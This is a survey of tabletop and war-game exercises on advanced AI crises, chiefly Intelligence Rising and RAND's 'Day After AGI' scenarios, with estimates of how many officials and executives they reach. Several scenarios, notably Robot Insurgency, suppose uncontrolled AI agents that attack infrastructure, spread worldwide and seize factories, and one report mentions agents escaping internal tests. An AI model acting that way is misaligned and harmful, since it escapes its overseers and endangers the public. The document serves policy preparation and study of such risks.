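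Cyber power matters in the game partly because a lead in it is enough to win, and treaties fail partly because the facilitator invites every party to break them in private. Both rules are defensible, since real governments consider cheating and real cyberattacks can be decisive. But the collapse of treaties in the game is weak evidence that real AI treaties would usually collapse.

The assumption about speed has held up better. The designers made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, but didn't intend to persuade players that this pace was accurate. By 2024, they thought the pace was closer to reality than they had expected.

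The designers were less successful at guessing who would lead. The game focuses on very large companies and introduces newcomers only as outside shocks, but by 2024 smaller firms were producing the most innovative systems. The designers had chosen Microsoft as a possible team largely because of its investment in OpenAI. By March 2025, according to Axios, teams could play OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek directly, and larger groups could add Google as a team.

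Another weakness of the study is that the same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They also compared notes regularly between games, so their agreement is less informative than agreement among three independent facilitators would be. They found most of their groups by word of mouth. Seven games were for university courses, five for effective altruism conferences and four for AI companies, and the study's list has no category for government bodies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of these weaknesses and would like other teams, in other parts of the world, to run similar games and compare results.

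### Since 2024

The 43 games in the study do not include a version that the designers introduced in 2023. It adds a policy tree, a structured set of options for governing advanced AI that reflects newer research. This could help players in government roles, who, according to the study, struggle to think of inventive actions. If they do better with the policy tree, that would suggest that earlier players lacked ideas more than the will to act. But a comparison would have to allow for the designers supplying the ideas.

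The charity has not published a total, so it's hard to say how many games have been played since July 2024. Brammer, Vora and colleagues write in *Science 2030* that more than 250 people have taken part, from governments, technology companies, think tanks and elsewhere. That is fewer than the study's figures imply. At the usual 8 to 12 players per game, the 38 games held outside conferences would have had roughly 300 to 450 participants, and the conference games had 20 to 60 each. The figure of 250 may cover only some of the sessions.

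*Science 2030* is also the name of a new game that the charity designed with Google DeepMind, based on Intelligence Rising. It covers how AI might affect science, where researchers, funders, companies and policymakers have different timetables and goals. In June 2026, the charity, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented the game in London, at a session that SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) advertised as a way to test the next five years of AI for science. A game about five years of scientific research doesn't have to involve a takeoff, so it is better evidence that the method is spreading than that there are more takeoff exercises.

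The designers have also promised to evaluate how the game affects players. CSER describes surveys before and after the game, observation during play and papers that would appear "shortly". In 2024, a note to Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* still listed further papers as forthcoming, and in 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that a separate study with surveys and interviews was under way. No evaluation appears to have come out by late 2026. Until one does, claims that the game changes players' minds depend on facilitators' impressions during and just after play.

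### Fixed rules or free play

Fixed rules make games comparable. If Alphabet starts with the same talent each time and needs the same dice rolls, a difference between two endings must come from the players, the dice or the facilitator's rulings. In free role-play, the starting positions and the facilitator's assumptions may differ as well. According to CSER, fixed rules also make the game easier to facilitate and let a wider range of people take part fully.

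Intelligence Rising has only some of these advantages, because its most important decisions are still open-ended. A player can propose a treaty, a coup or a scholarship programme, and the facilitator decides how many dice it gets. The rules specify what an extra point of cyber power is worth, but not how much cyber power a government could gain in two years.

A fixed list of teams also leaves out some actors. The early free-form games included militaries, campaign groups, the United Nations and health ministries. The designers dropped such roles after finding that players without advanced AI research, or direct authority over it, had few useful moves and hardly affected the ending. This may reflect the real world, but it may equally reflect the facilitators' assumptions about it, since they decided whether a protest movement or a UN resolution achieved anything. Later games could not show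 that dropping these roles was a mistake, because nobody played them.

Designers can learn more from a game with fixed rules by changing one rule at a time. They could remove the victory for cyber power, or let all the teams win together if they launch a safe system under a treaty, and see whether players still race. The core rules stayed almost the same throughout the 43 games, which helped the facilitators compare games but meant they never ran this kind of test. Testing would be slow because each game takes four hours to play, and even with ten games under each version, the results would still depend a lot on dice rolls.

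Two of the five versions of Intelligence Rising that CSER lists are still free-form. One is for large groups, and the other is for training AI researchers and high-level decision makers. The people whose choices would matter most in a takeoff may therefore be playing the version whose results are hardest to compare.

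## How RAND's crisis exercises on advanced AI work

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people meet as a committee, hear about a crisis involving advanced AI, and have two hours to work out advice for an imaginary president. The exercises, which belong to a series called Infinite Potential, have no dice, rival teams or winner. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 of them with nine scenarios, for a total of 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the series, now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds.

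### Two hours, step by step

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in the most detail. Players need no preparation. In many sessions they act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Each player speaks for a department without having to imitate its head. In other sessions, RAND assigns no roles and asks players to rely on their own experience.

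The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Anything it doesn't change stays as it is today, including national politics, foreign relations and weak points in computer networks. Players therefore don't have to learn a fictional world first, which matters when a session lasts only two hours.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, which options it has and what each might lead to. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the group repeats these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks players what they now think of their first decisions. Some sessions add "backcasting", in which players work backwards from the crisis to discuss what could have prevented or softened it.

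RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn don't change it. A group that wanted to confront China gets the same news as one that wanted to call Beijing. This makes the game a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame under the Ministry of Defence's definition.

A dedicated note-taker listens for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are the judgements on which the group's advice depends, such as who is behind an attack. Capabilities are things the players wish the government had, and playbooks are plans they wish someone had written and tested. RAND's note-takers record needs that a discussion implies as well as those that players state. For example, if the player speaking for the Treasury asks whether the government can switch off delivery robots in one city without stopping ambulances in the next, the note-taker might record an issue (which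 machines are dangerous), a capability (a way to shut down some machines and leave others running) and a playbook (who calls the manufacturers, and in what order).

RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs of one scenario and publish an after-action report. They keep the format simple so that they can repeat it with very different groups. Nobody knows what form an AI crisis would take, so they want to hear from people in different fields, such as diplomacy, banking and engineering.

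### The older "Day After" method

The name comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. RAND turned the idea into a planning method in the early 1990s, according to Lawson. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, used the method to study how the US government might react as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Groups of 6 to 12 people began on "the day of" a nuclear threat and moved to "the day after" someone had used a weapon. Then they went back months or years to "the day before" and considered which policies might have made the crisis less likely. At each step, they produced a memo for the president.

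Millot and colleagues considered having one team play the United States against another playing a new nuclear power. They decided against it because the games might have diverged, leaving little to compare, and because running them would have distracted the researchers from watching the players. They also rejected a questionnaire, partly because percentages would have looked more precise than they were. A total of 239 people took part in at least one of four scenarios. The researchers did not claim that the results were statistically relevant, but believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington.

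Using several scenarios was useful because, from only one, the researchers might have concluded that Washington was generally timid or generally belligerent. Players mostly leaned against intervening when control of the Soviet arsenal broke down or two South Asian countries fought a nuclear war, but they mostly favoured military action in the Middle East and Korea, where they saw important American interests at stake.

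RAND soon applied the method to computer networks. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe an exercise they ran six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went. Senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry faced a conflict with Iran in which attacks on networks could reach the United States itself. It was hard to distinguish an attack from an accident and even harder to identify who was responsible.

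The AGI exercises keep the first two steps and make "the day before" optional, which probably affects the results. In 1993, many players concluded that policy should focus on preventing the crises they had just played. Players who skip "the day before" have more reason to ask for better ways to respond.

### Why RAND rehearses a crisis

Smith and colleagues expect US policy on AGI to develop through crises and incidents that force a response. They think the government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. AGI's effects could be very large, but people don't agree on what it is, let alone what it will do first. The government can still prepare for a crisis whose details it can't predict. For example, if several quite different crises would all require someone who can examine an unfamiliar AI model within a day, the government can find that person now.

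Players in the AI Futures Project's exercise usually follow one takeoff all the way to superintelligence, while RAND's players rehearse single crises. The disagreement is largely about whether incidents will come early enough, and do little enough damage, for governments to learn from them. If AI research sped up as it does in *AI 2027*, the first alarming incident and superintelligence could be months apart, and a government that only reacted might get one or two chances to respond. If progress were slower, rehearsing single crises would be a better use of an official's two hours, because the official might face such a decision next year. RAND's exercises also require players to accept fewer assumptions, since someone who finds superintelligence absurd can still take a cyberattack seriously.

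As a result, many of RAND's sessions are takeoff exercises only in a loose sense. In Robot Insurgency, the AI spreads around the world, but the story doesn't depend on it becoming more capable while the players deliberate.

The US Air Force sponsored the 1993 study, and RAND ran the 1995 exercises because it had been asked to support a Pentagon board on information warfare. RAND started the AGI exercises itself, without an order from any government department, and pays for them with gifts and income from its other work. Smith and colleagues list donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom also fund other work on AI risk, and state that donors have no influence over findings. RAND lists its own income, unrestricted gifts and its investment fund as the funding sources for the newest report on the AGI exercises, from November 2026.

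### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the other 33. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The officials came from the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, finance and commerce, and from the intelligence agencies.

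The first turn begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible. The committee has to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

All four groups argued about the attacker, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

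| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | How they saw China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | As the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | As a useful member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | As a partner needed at once |

The players didn't think the government could do all of this at once. It can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China to help secure the world's networks. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China is responsible and a 40 percent chance that a rogue AI is. Mobilising may look like the better choice, but if a rogue AI is responsible, the United States will have threatened the country whose help it most needs. A group could therefore reason sensibly in the first turn and still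 start the second in a bad position.

Players asked for faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks and looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive action. This suggests that poor information could make such a crisis escalate even if nobody wanted it to.

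Every group wanted to shut down the machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could. Players didn't know which machines were in use or which were most at risk. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security calls critical. A shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since software switches might fail on a compromised machine. In two sessions, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

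The second turn takes place a week later. The intelligence agencies confirm that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups now wanted to strike back, but nobody knew how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over an area. All four also wanted to work with China and wished a back channel on rogue AI already existed. They wanted backups that could replace infected systems in finance, food and health care. Some players argued that only AI could defend against AI, so the country would need a plan to keep developing it during the attack. Because the AI was silent, players asked for research on what might motivate such a system and how to communicate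 with it.

Players disagreed about whether to ask civilians for help. Some thought the threat might justify it, perhaps even asking people to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that people might wreck equipment the country needed and make matters worse. The two groups that discussed public messaging never settled this.

Only one of the four groups raised the problem that a rogue AI that had spread this far would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system. The committee might then have no safe way of contacting the companies and governments whose help it wanted. If so, much of what all four groups recommended in the second turn would have been difficult to carry out. Repeating the exercise with different people is useful because one group may raise a point that matters more than those all the groups share.

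### Two Moonshots and the other scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of the RAND scenario closest to an AI takeoff. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims it has already reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

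Players first had to decide whether a 12-month programme was technically plausible, and whether the company had really built AGI or only passed a test of its own choosing. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more capital investment and looser energy rules, and some saw a case for giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed mainly about how much being first to AGI would be worth. Those who thought it would give a country a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively, even if this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, and were more willing to consider steps that might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. RAND lets players bring their own opinions, whereas the AI Futures Project's Plan A variant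 starts with a president who is very worried about AI. Two Moonshots is therefore a better guide to what people in Washington might disagree about, though Predd and colleagues don't report how many players took each side.

The definition of AGI affected how much time players thought they had. A week's delay could be harmful if AGI means a system that can soon improve itself beyond human control or competition, but the government has time to check the company's claim if AGI means a program that does well on a broad set of tests. Two players could agree about what the company had built and still disagree about the urgency because they defined AGI differently.

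Viral Uplift, the scenario about an AI-designed virus, has been run ten times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or only makes existing ones worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Restrictions could slow useful research and trade as well as weapons development. The players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. These would help in any pandemic, including a natural one, so a government could improve them without settling the argument about AI.

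RAND has also reported on six runs of Cyber Surprise, a scenario about a crisis involving both AI and cybersecurity. Sunnylands (2026), a conference centre in California, included an exercise of that name in a retreat it held with RAND in May. The guests included senior officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff from both parties and leaders of AI companies. According to Sunnylands, the exercise brought out shared concerns about whether existing systems could keep up with AI, and many guests left with a new sense of urgency.

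The largest set of runs concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) pools 26 sessions of two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every session warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers quickly enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. The scenarios assume that advanced AI causes severe economic disruption, so the warning partly repeats what RAND had told the players. It is better evidence about the safety nets, which the players judged inadequate, than about how likely the job losses are.

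Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes an exercise in which players act as leaders of companies and civil society groups. Such leaders have no seat on the National Security Council but might act before it does. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, published research and five RAND exercises to identify what they could do under existing laws. AI developers could keep separate risk teams and create formal channels for raising concerns. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business, and employers and unions could plan for workers to change jobs. The study combines its three sources, so it is hard to tell which of these ideas came from the exercises.

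The after-action reports together cover about 50 sessions. Since RAND has run hundreds, most sessions have probably produced no public findings so far.

### Three sessions in Europe

RAND's European branch used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the three sessions. Each had 15 to 20 serving senior officials, who played members of their country's Cabinet. These groups were closer to the people who would face a real crisis than most of the Robot Insurgency groups were.

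In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging an industry the country has chosen to support. The government also can't test the model independently, so it depends on the company's account of the risks, which may be biased.

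The officials spend the first turn discussing how to deal with one company. In the second, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints and makes its weights public, so anyone can download and run it. The government loses what influence it had, because no single company's cooperation can now contain the problem.

Officials debated whether to protect vulnerable systems by restricting access to the model or by simulating attacks to find the systems' weak points. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly with rivals. They found that giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk was more useful than issuing a general public warning or saying nothing.

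Officials in these sessions had no agreed threshold for when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing when they could have been responding. The researchers saw this happen, which makes it stronger evidence than a list of things players wanted. A real Cabinet would have more than two hours, but it would also have more people with reasons to call the situation routine. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand would take little effort, although a government might still hesitate to apply it to a company it had funded.

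### What recurs from one report to the next

Governments in these exercises repeatedly lack someone they trust to examine an AI system. In Two Moonshots, players couldn't judge whether a company had built AGI. In Robot Insurgency, they couldn't identify the attacker, and many pointed out that the relevant experts mostly work in the private sector. The European officials had to rely on the developer. A government could build its own team or arrange for quick help from AI companies. Help from companies would probably be faster to arrange, but it would be least useful when the company is the problem, as in the FlowGPT scenario.

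Players also wanted plans that didn't exist. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted a way to find, track and shut down compromised systems. In Europe, officials wanted agreed thresholds and international arrangements that could take effect quickly, because negotiations begun during the crisis were too slow. In all three cases, players also wanted better channels between government and the companies that build AI. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a separate RAND study, likewise recommends more AI expertise in government and more resilient infrastructure, as well as further wargames.

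The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They all come from one organisation, and several share authors. The note-takers in the Infinite Potential sessions look for missing capabilities and playbooks, so they are likely to find some. The scenarios also withhold the information that players then request. If the first briefing in Robot Insurgency had named the attacker, players would have had little reason to prioritise attribution.

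Players in the 1995 exercises wanted someone in the president's office to take charge, an assessment of which systems were most exposed, and a minimum set of networks that would keep the country running during an attack. They also struggled to tell who was attacking. Thirty years later, players in the AI exercises asked for many of the same things. Perhaps the government never fixed these problems, or perhaps almost any committee would make these requests after an unexplained attack on its networks, in which case another ten sessions would produce the same list.

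One difference was that the 1995 groups broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would be an ineffective defence and might be impossible, while all the Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down at least some systems. The technology may explain this, since taking a self-driving car off the road is easier than switching off a power grid. But the first turn of Robot Insurgency also included the idea of shutting down digital systems, so the players didn't have to think of it themselves.

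### What two hours leave out

In a two-hour exercise with 13 players and half an hour of briefings, each player has about seven minutes to speak. That is enough to raise an objection, but not to work through a plan for shutting down robots made by dozens of companies. The exercise is also too short to reproduce the fatigue, leaks and disputes over authority that build up over weeks of a real crisis. A committee that agrees on sensible advice in two hours may still be unable to get its departments to carry it out.

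No one in RAND's exercises plays China, the AI company or the rogue AI. If players recommend a back channel to Beijing, no other player can reject it. In Intelligence Rising, other teams can cheat or attack, and agreements often collapse as a result. RAND's sessions avoid building an assumption about Chinese behaviour into the rules, but they can't test how well a recommendation would work if the response were hostile.

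Players also don't have to give up anything to add to their wish lists, even when they ask for backup systems for finance, food and health care. If RAND gave each group a fixed budget before the crisis and had them choose which capabilities to buy, the notes would show what players wanted most. Without that limit, a request that comes up in every session may be urgent or merely easy to agree on.

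The sessions also don't show that the crises are likely. In 1995, players took the danger from network attacks more seriously as the exercise went on. Molander and colleagues did too, and thought that spending more time on the subject revealed more hard problems. They may all have been learning about a real danger, but spending hours on a disaster scenario could have the same effect. Lawson notes that the United States is now at war with Iran, the attacker in one of RAND's cyber scenarios from the 1990s, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

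Smith and colleagues have proposed changing later runs of Robot Insurgency to learn more from the two-hour exercise. They may let players trace the attack quickly, or add the infrastructure protection that earlier groups wanted. They may also give players a finished playbook to criticise. If groups that know who attacked still can't agree on what to do, faster attribution would solve less of the problem than the first four groups believed.

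## Who runs the exercises and which decision makers they reach

RAND, the AI Futures Project and the charity behind Intelligence Rising have run nearly all the publicly documented takeoff exercises. They recruit players in different ways, which largely explains who has taken part.

RAND invites the participants in its exercises. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues started with current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. They then added agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's experts, and policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. Officials who consider AGI a distraction are less likely to be on such a list, and probably less likely to accept an invitation.

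Intelligence Rising relied mostly on word of mouth. CSER describes its audience as present and future decision makers, and so far the games seem to have reached more future ones than present ones. Of the 38 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues count outside conferences, 22 were for university courses, student groups, academics or training programmes. The latest of the four games for AI companies was in May 2023. In at least 25 of all 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

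### Smaller organisers

On March 26, 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on superintelligence in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people attended, including Canadian security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives.

They considered five versions of the year 2030, set out in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's 2026 report *AI National Security Scenarios*. In the mildest, AI has hardly improved. In the second, it is more advanced but still short of AGI, and society has come to depend on it. The other three involve superintelligence: two or more rivals control their own systems, one actor controls the only system, or nobody is in control. The organisers built these scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how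 well people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier.

Participants therefore discussed where a takeoff might lead but did not have to make decisions during one, such as whether to stop a project while a rival continues. This kind of workshop does cover more possibilities in a day than a RAND group does in two hours, and someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming can still contribute to the first two scenarios.

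The participants' recommendations included preventing anyone anywhere from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had found the risk tolerable. It would be useful to know whether an intelligence officer or an AI researcher suggested this, but the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard without revealing who said it or who was there.

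Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players first received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system, then signs of foreign interference, and then indications that China might have discovered AGI. They played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and also China, which nobody plays in RAND's committee. One attendee, Peter Huang, concluded that the government had "no plan, no manual" for such events. The players came from the symposium, whose attendees worked in government, industry, universities and think tanks, so someone who played the CIA didn't necessarily work for any government.

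The venture capital firm Lux Capital designs games for executives. At the Space Transformation Summit, eight leaders played four rounds of one of these games. They played as heads of AI companies or as government bodies and tried to reach AI milestones before China. The Aerospace Corporation, which co-hosted the summit, reports that its chief technology officer, another company's chief executive and a US Space Force lieutenant colonel discussed the experience afterwards. Lux also offers a kit that other groups can use to play *No Man's Land*, a game in which American voters elect a comedian who has promised to replace all government employees with AI. Because others can use the kit, Lux may not know how many people have played.

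Volunteers also run the AI Futures Project's exercise for the public. Parzival, the host of *AI Endgame Simulation Game* in Munich, asked people to spend ten minutes on the *AI 2027* website beforehand and let them choose their own roles. Each month of the story took ten minutes. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a session with additional roles for the press and the public. Such sessions could train future facilitators, but they probably reach few current officeholders, and the project's own total may not include them.

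### Government drills with companies

Governments and AI companies have also taken part in joint exercises that did not involve a takeoff. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 experts from governments and companies to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour simulation of a cyberattack involving an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* lists officials from Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir among the participants. CISA kept the details of the attack secret, as is usual for such drills, but said it concerned current threats. A blog post, *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025), mentions a follow-up in San Francisco.

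CISA official Clayton Romans said the drill had helped the agency work out whom to contact at each company after an AI incident, and had helped the companies work out whom to contact in the government. Players in RAND's exercises often wanted channels like these, so the drill could be useful in a takeoff, but it didn't give participants practice in deciding what to do about an AI that keeps improving.

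The US Army has attracted more senior executives. Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll hosted about 15 chief executives in September 2025, whose companies were together worth more than $15 trillion. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the second session, in April 2026, when 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI spent half a day at the Pentagon. In the scenario, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond, and the Army asked which existing AI tools would help.

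Chief executives will evidently attend a tabletop exercise when a senior official invites them and their companies might win business from it. An exercise about when to stop training a model would give them less reason to attend.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic AI risks, ran an exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, on January 30, 2025. Emergency services and federal officials discussed how publicly available AI tools might delay their response or damage public trust in them. According to the group's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), the session concentrated on threats expected within the next 6 to 12 months. The group's founder, Thomas Larsen, is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. The session was not a takeoff exercise, even though its organiser is concerned with catastrophic risks.

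### What the companies rehearse on their own

AI companies also hold exercises without outsiders. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after an AI disaster. The disaster could start with AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests or someone misusing an already available model.

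The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because many members of Congress know little about the technology, much of the economy depends on building AI infrastructure, and people can already download many capable models. The companies are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress. Executives don't expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a catastrophe.

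So these exercises mainly rehearse the political aftermath. Curi does not describe the choices that company players face in a takeoff exercise, such as whether to delay a model or tell the government what the model can do. A company preparing for angry legislators may learn something about its own safety practices, but it could also improve its lobbying plan and leave those practices unchanged.

OpenAI told Curi that it holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. This description fits an ordinary tabletop exercise, and the scenarios could include a takeoff. Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear whether either company has rehearsed a takeoff, or how often.

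### The known efforts

The table is current as of December 2026. A seat is one person's place in one session, and the ranges are estimates based on typical group sizes.

| Organiser and date | Format | Sessions | Seats | Participants | Takeoff played? | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, "Day After AGI", 2026 total undated | Two-hour crisis committee | 52 by October 2025, now hundreds | About 700 by October 2025 | Current and former officials, analysts, industry | In a few scenarios, loosely | Reports on about 50 sessions |
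| RAND Europe and partners, report of July 2026 | Two-turn crisis cabinet | 3 | 45–60 | Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France | No | Joint report |
| AI Futures Project, before and after April 2025 | Four-hour role-play | Over 30 | 240–420 | AI company researchers, congressional staff, journalists | Yes | Scenarios, but no tally of games |
| Intelligence Rising, September 2020 to July 2024 | Team game with dice | 43 | 400–750 | Mostly students, researchers and NGOs | Yes | Facilitators' study |
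| Privy Council Office and CIGI, March 2025 | One-day workshop | 1 | About 30 | Security officials, researchers, industry | Discussed only | Summary report |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | Crisis simulation | 1 | Not stated | Symposium attendees | Partly | Short account |
| Lux Capital, summit game, undated | Four-round game | 1 | 8 | Executives, military | A race to AI milestones | Discussion afterwards |
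| CISA, June 2024 | Four-hour drill | 1, plus a follow-up | Over 50 in the first | Government and company experts | No | Scenario secret |
| Center for AI Policy, January 2025 | Scenario discussion | 1 | Not stated | Emergency services, officials | No | Press release |
| U.S. Army, September 2025 and April 2026 | Exercises with industry | 2 | About 29 from industry | Chief executives, security executives | No | News story |
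| AI companies, reported October 2026 | Internal planning | Unknown | Unknown | Top executives | Unknown | No reports |

### Seats, people and principals

The estimate for RAND comes from the 1,400 player hours that Girven reported for the first 52 sessions. At two hours a session, that makes 700 seats, or 13 to 14 a session. Groups were slightly smaller, at about 12, in Robot Insurgency and, according to Shenk and colleagues, in Viral Uplift. At that size, 52 sessions would have had about 620 seats.

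RAND hasn't published a seat count for the hundreds of sessions it has run. If "hundreds" means 200, and the groups stayed at 12 to 14 people, the total would be 2,400 to 2,800 seats. Adding the other two large programmes brings the estimate to between 3,000 and 4,000. This estimate could be much too low if RAND has run 400 sessions, or too high if RAND's session count includes simulations with fewer players. It also leaves out every Intelligence Rising game since July 2024.

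The number of people is smaller than the number of seats because some people play more than once. *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, for example, is by someone who played in both Plan A and Optimal China. RAND's own analysts could also play several of its scenarios. If 100 people each took three of RAND's first 700 seats and everyone else played once, those seats would represent 500 people.

The programmes' networks also overlap. Matt Chessen co-wrote RAND's reports on Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift, and the AI Futures Project thanks him for comments on *AI 2027*. Adding up each organiser's players could therefore count some people twice, even if all the records were perfect.

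Far fewer seats go to principals, the people at the top of an organisation who can give the orders. Only seven of the 17 current or former officials in Robot Insurgency were principals, and they made up 14 percent of all the players. At the same share, about 100 of RAND's first 700 seats would have gone to principals. This estimate is very rough because one Robot Insurgency group of 12 had no principals and another group of 11 had three. The number in office at the time would be lower still, because Smith and colleagues group current and former principals together, and the senior people they describe include former deputy secretaries.

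Staff can still be a good audience. In the first hours of a crisis, a cabinet secretary mostly chooses between options that staff have prepared, and some staff later become principals. But a staff member may learn in an exercise that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a model, and then still have to persuade a superior who wasn't there. Staff also can't learn from a game without their secretary how the secretary would react to bad news from a company that the president likes.

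The president, a dozen or so senior officials and the heads of a handful of companies might make the decisions in an American takeoff. A few hundred seats for principals would be plenty if they included these people, but organisers could run another hundred sessions without reaching any of them. A single afternoon session with eight of them would reach a large share of the group. The total number of seats is therefore a better measure of how much organisers are doing than of whom they reach.

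### Who comes and who stays away

The most frequent participants work in or around US national security, at research organisations, or in AI safety and governance. Many were interested in advanced AI before they played. Researchers from the leading AI companies have joined the AI Futures Project's games, and company leaders attended the retreat at Sunnylands where RAND ran Cyber Surprise. However, the largest known gathering of chief executives was for the Army's exercise on adopting AI.

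Elected politicians rarely appear among the participants. Congressional staff have joined the AI Futures Project's games and the Sunnylands retreat, but neither organiser mentions serving members of Congress. A member may still have taken part unannounced. AI companies focus much of their own preparation on educating Congress, so its members may be hearing about AI disasters from the companies they would have to regulate, without having worked through one in an exercise.

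Outside the United States, the record is patchy. The three European sessions that Shamir and colleagues describe reached more serving officials than Robot Insurgency did, but the officials practised for criminal misuse of AI. About half of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place in Britain, but none of those had a client listed as a government body. Three more took place in Belgium, where the main EU institutions are, for an NGO and two training programmes.

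China is a player in many of these scenarios, but the organisers name no Chinese officials among their participants. Only one of the 43 Intelligence Rising games was held in Asia, for a student group in Singapore. Chinese ministries and companies may well run their own exercises, which they would have little reason to announce in English.

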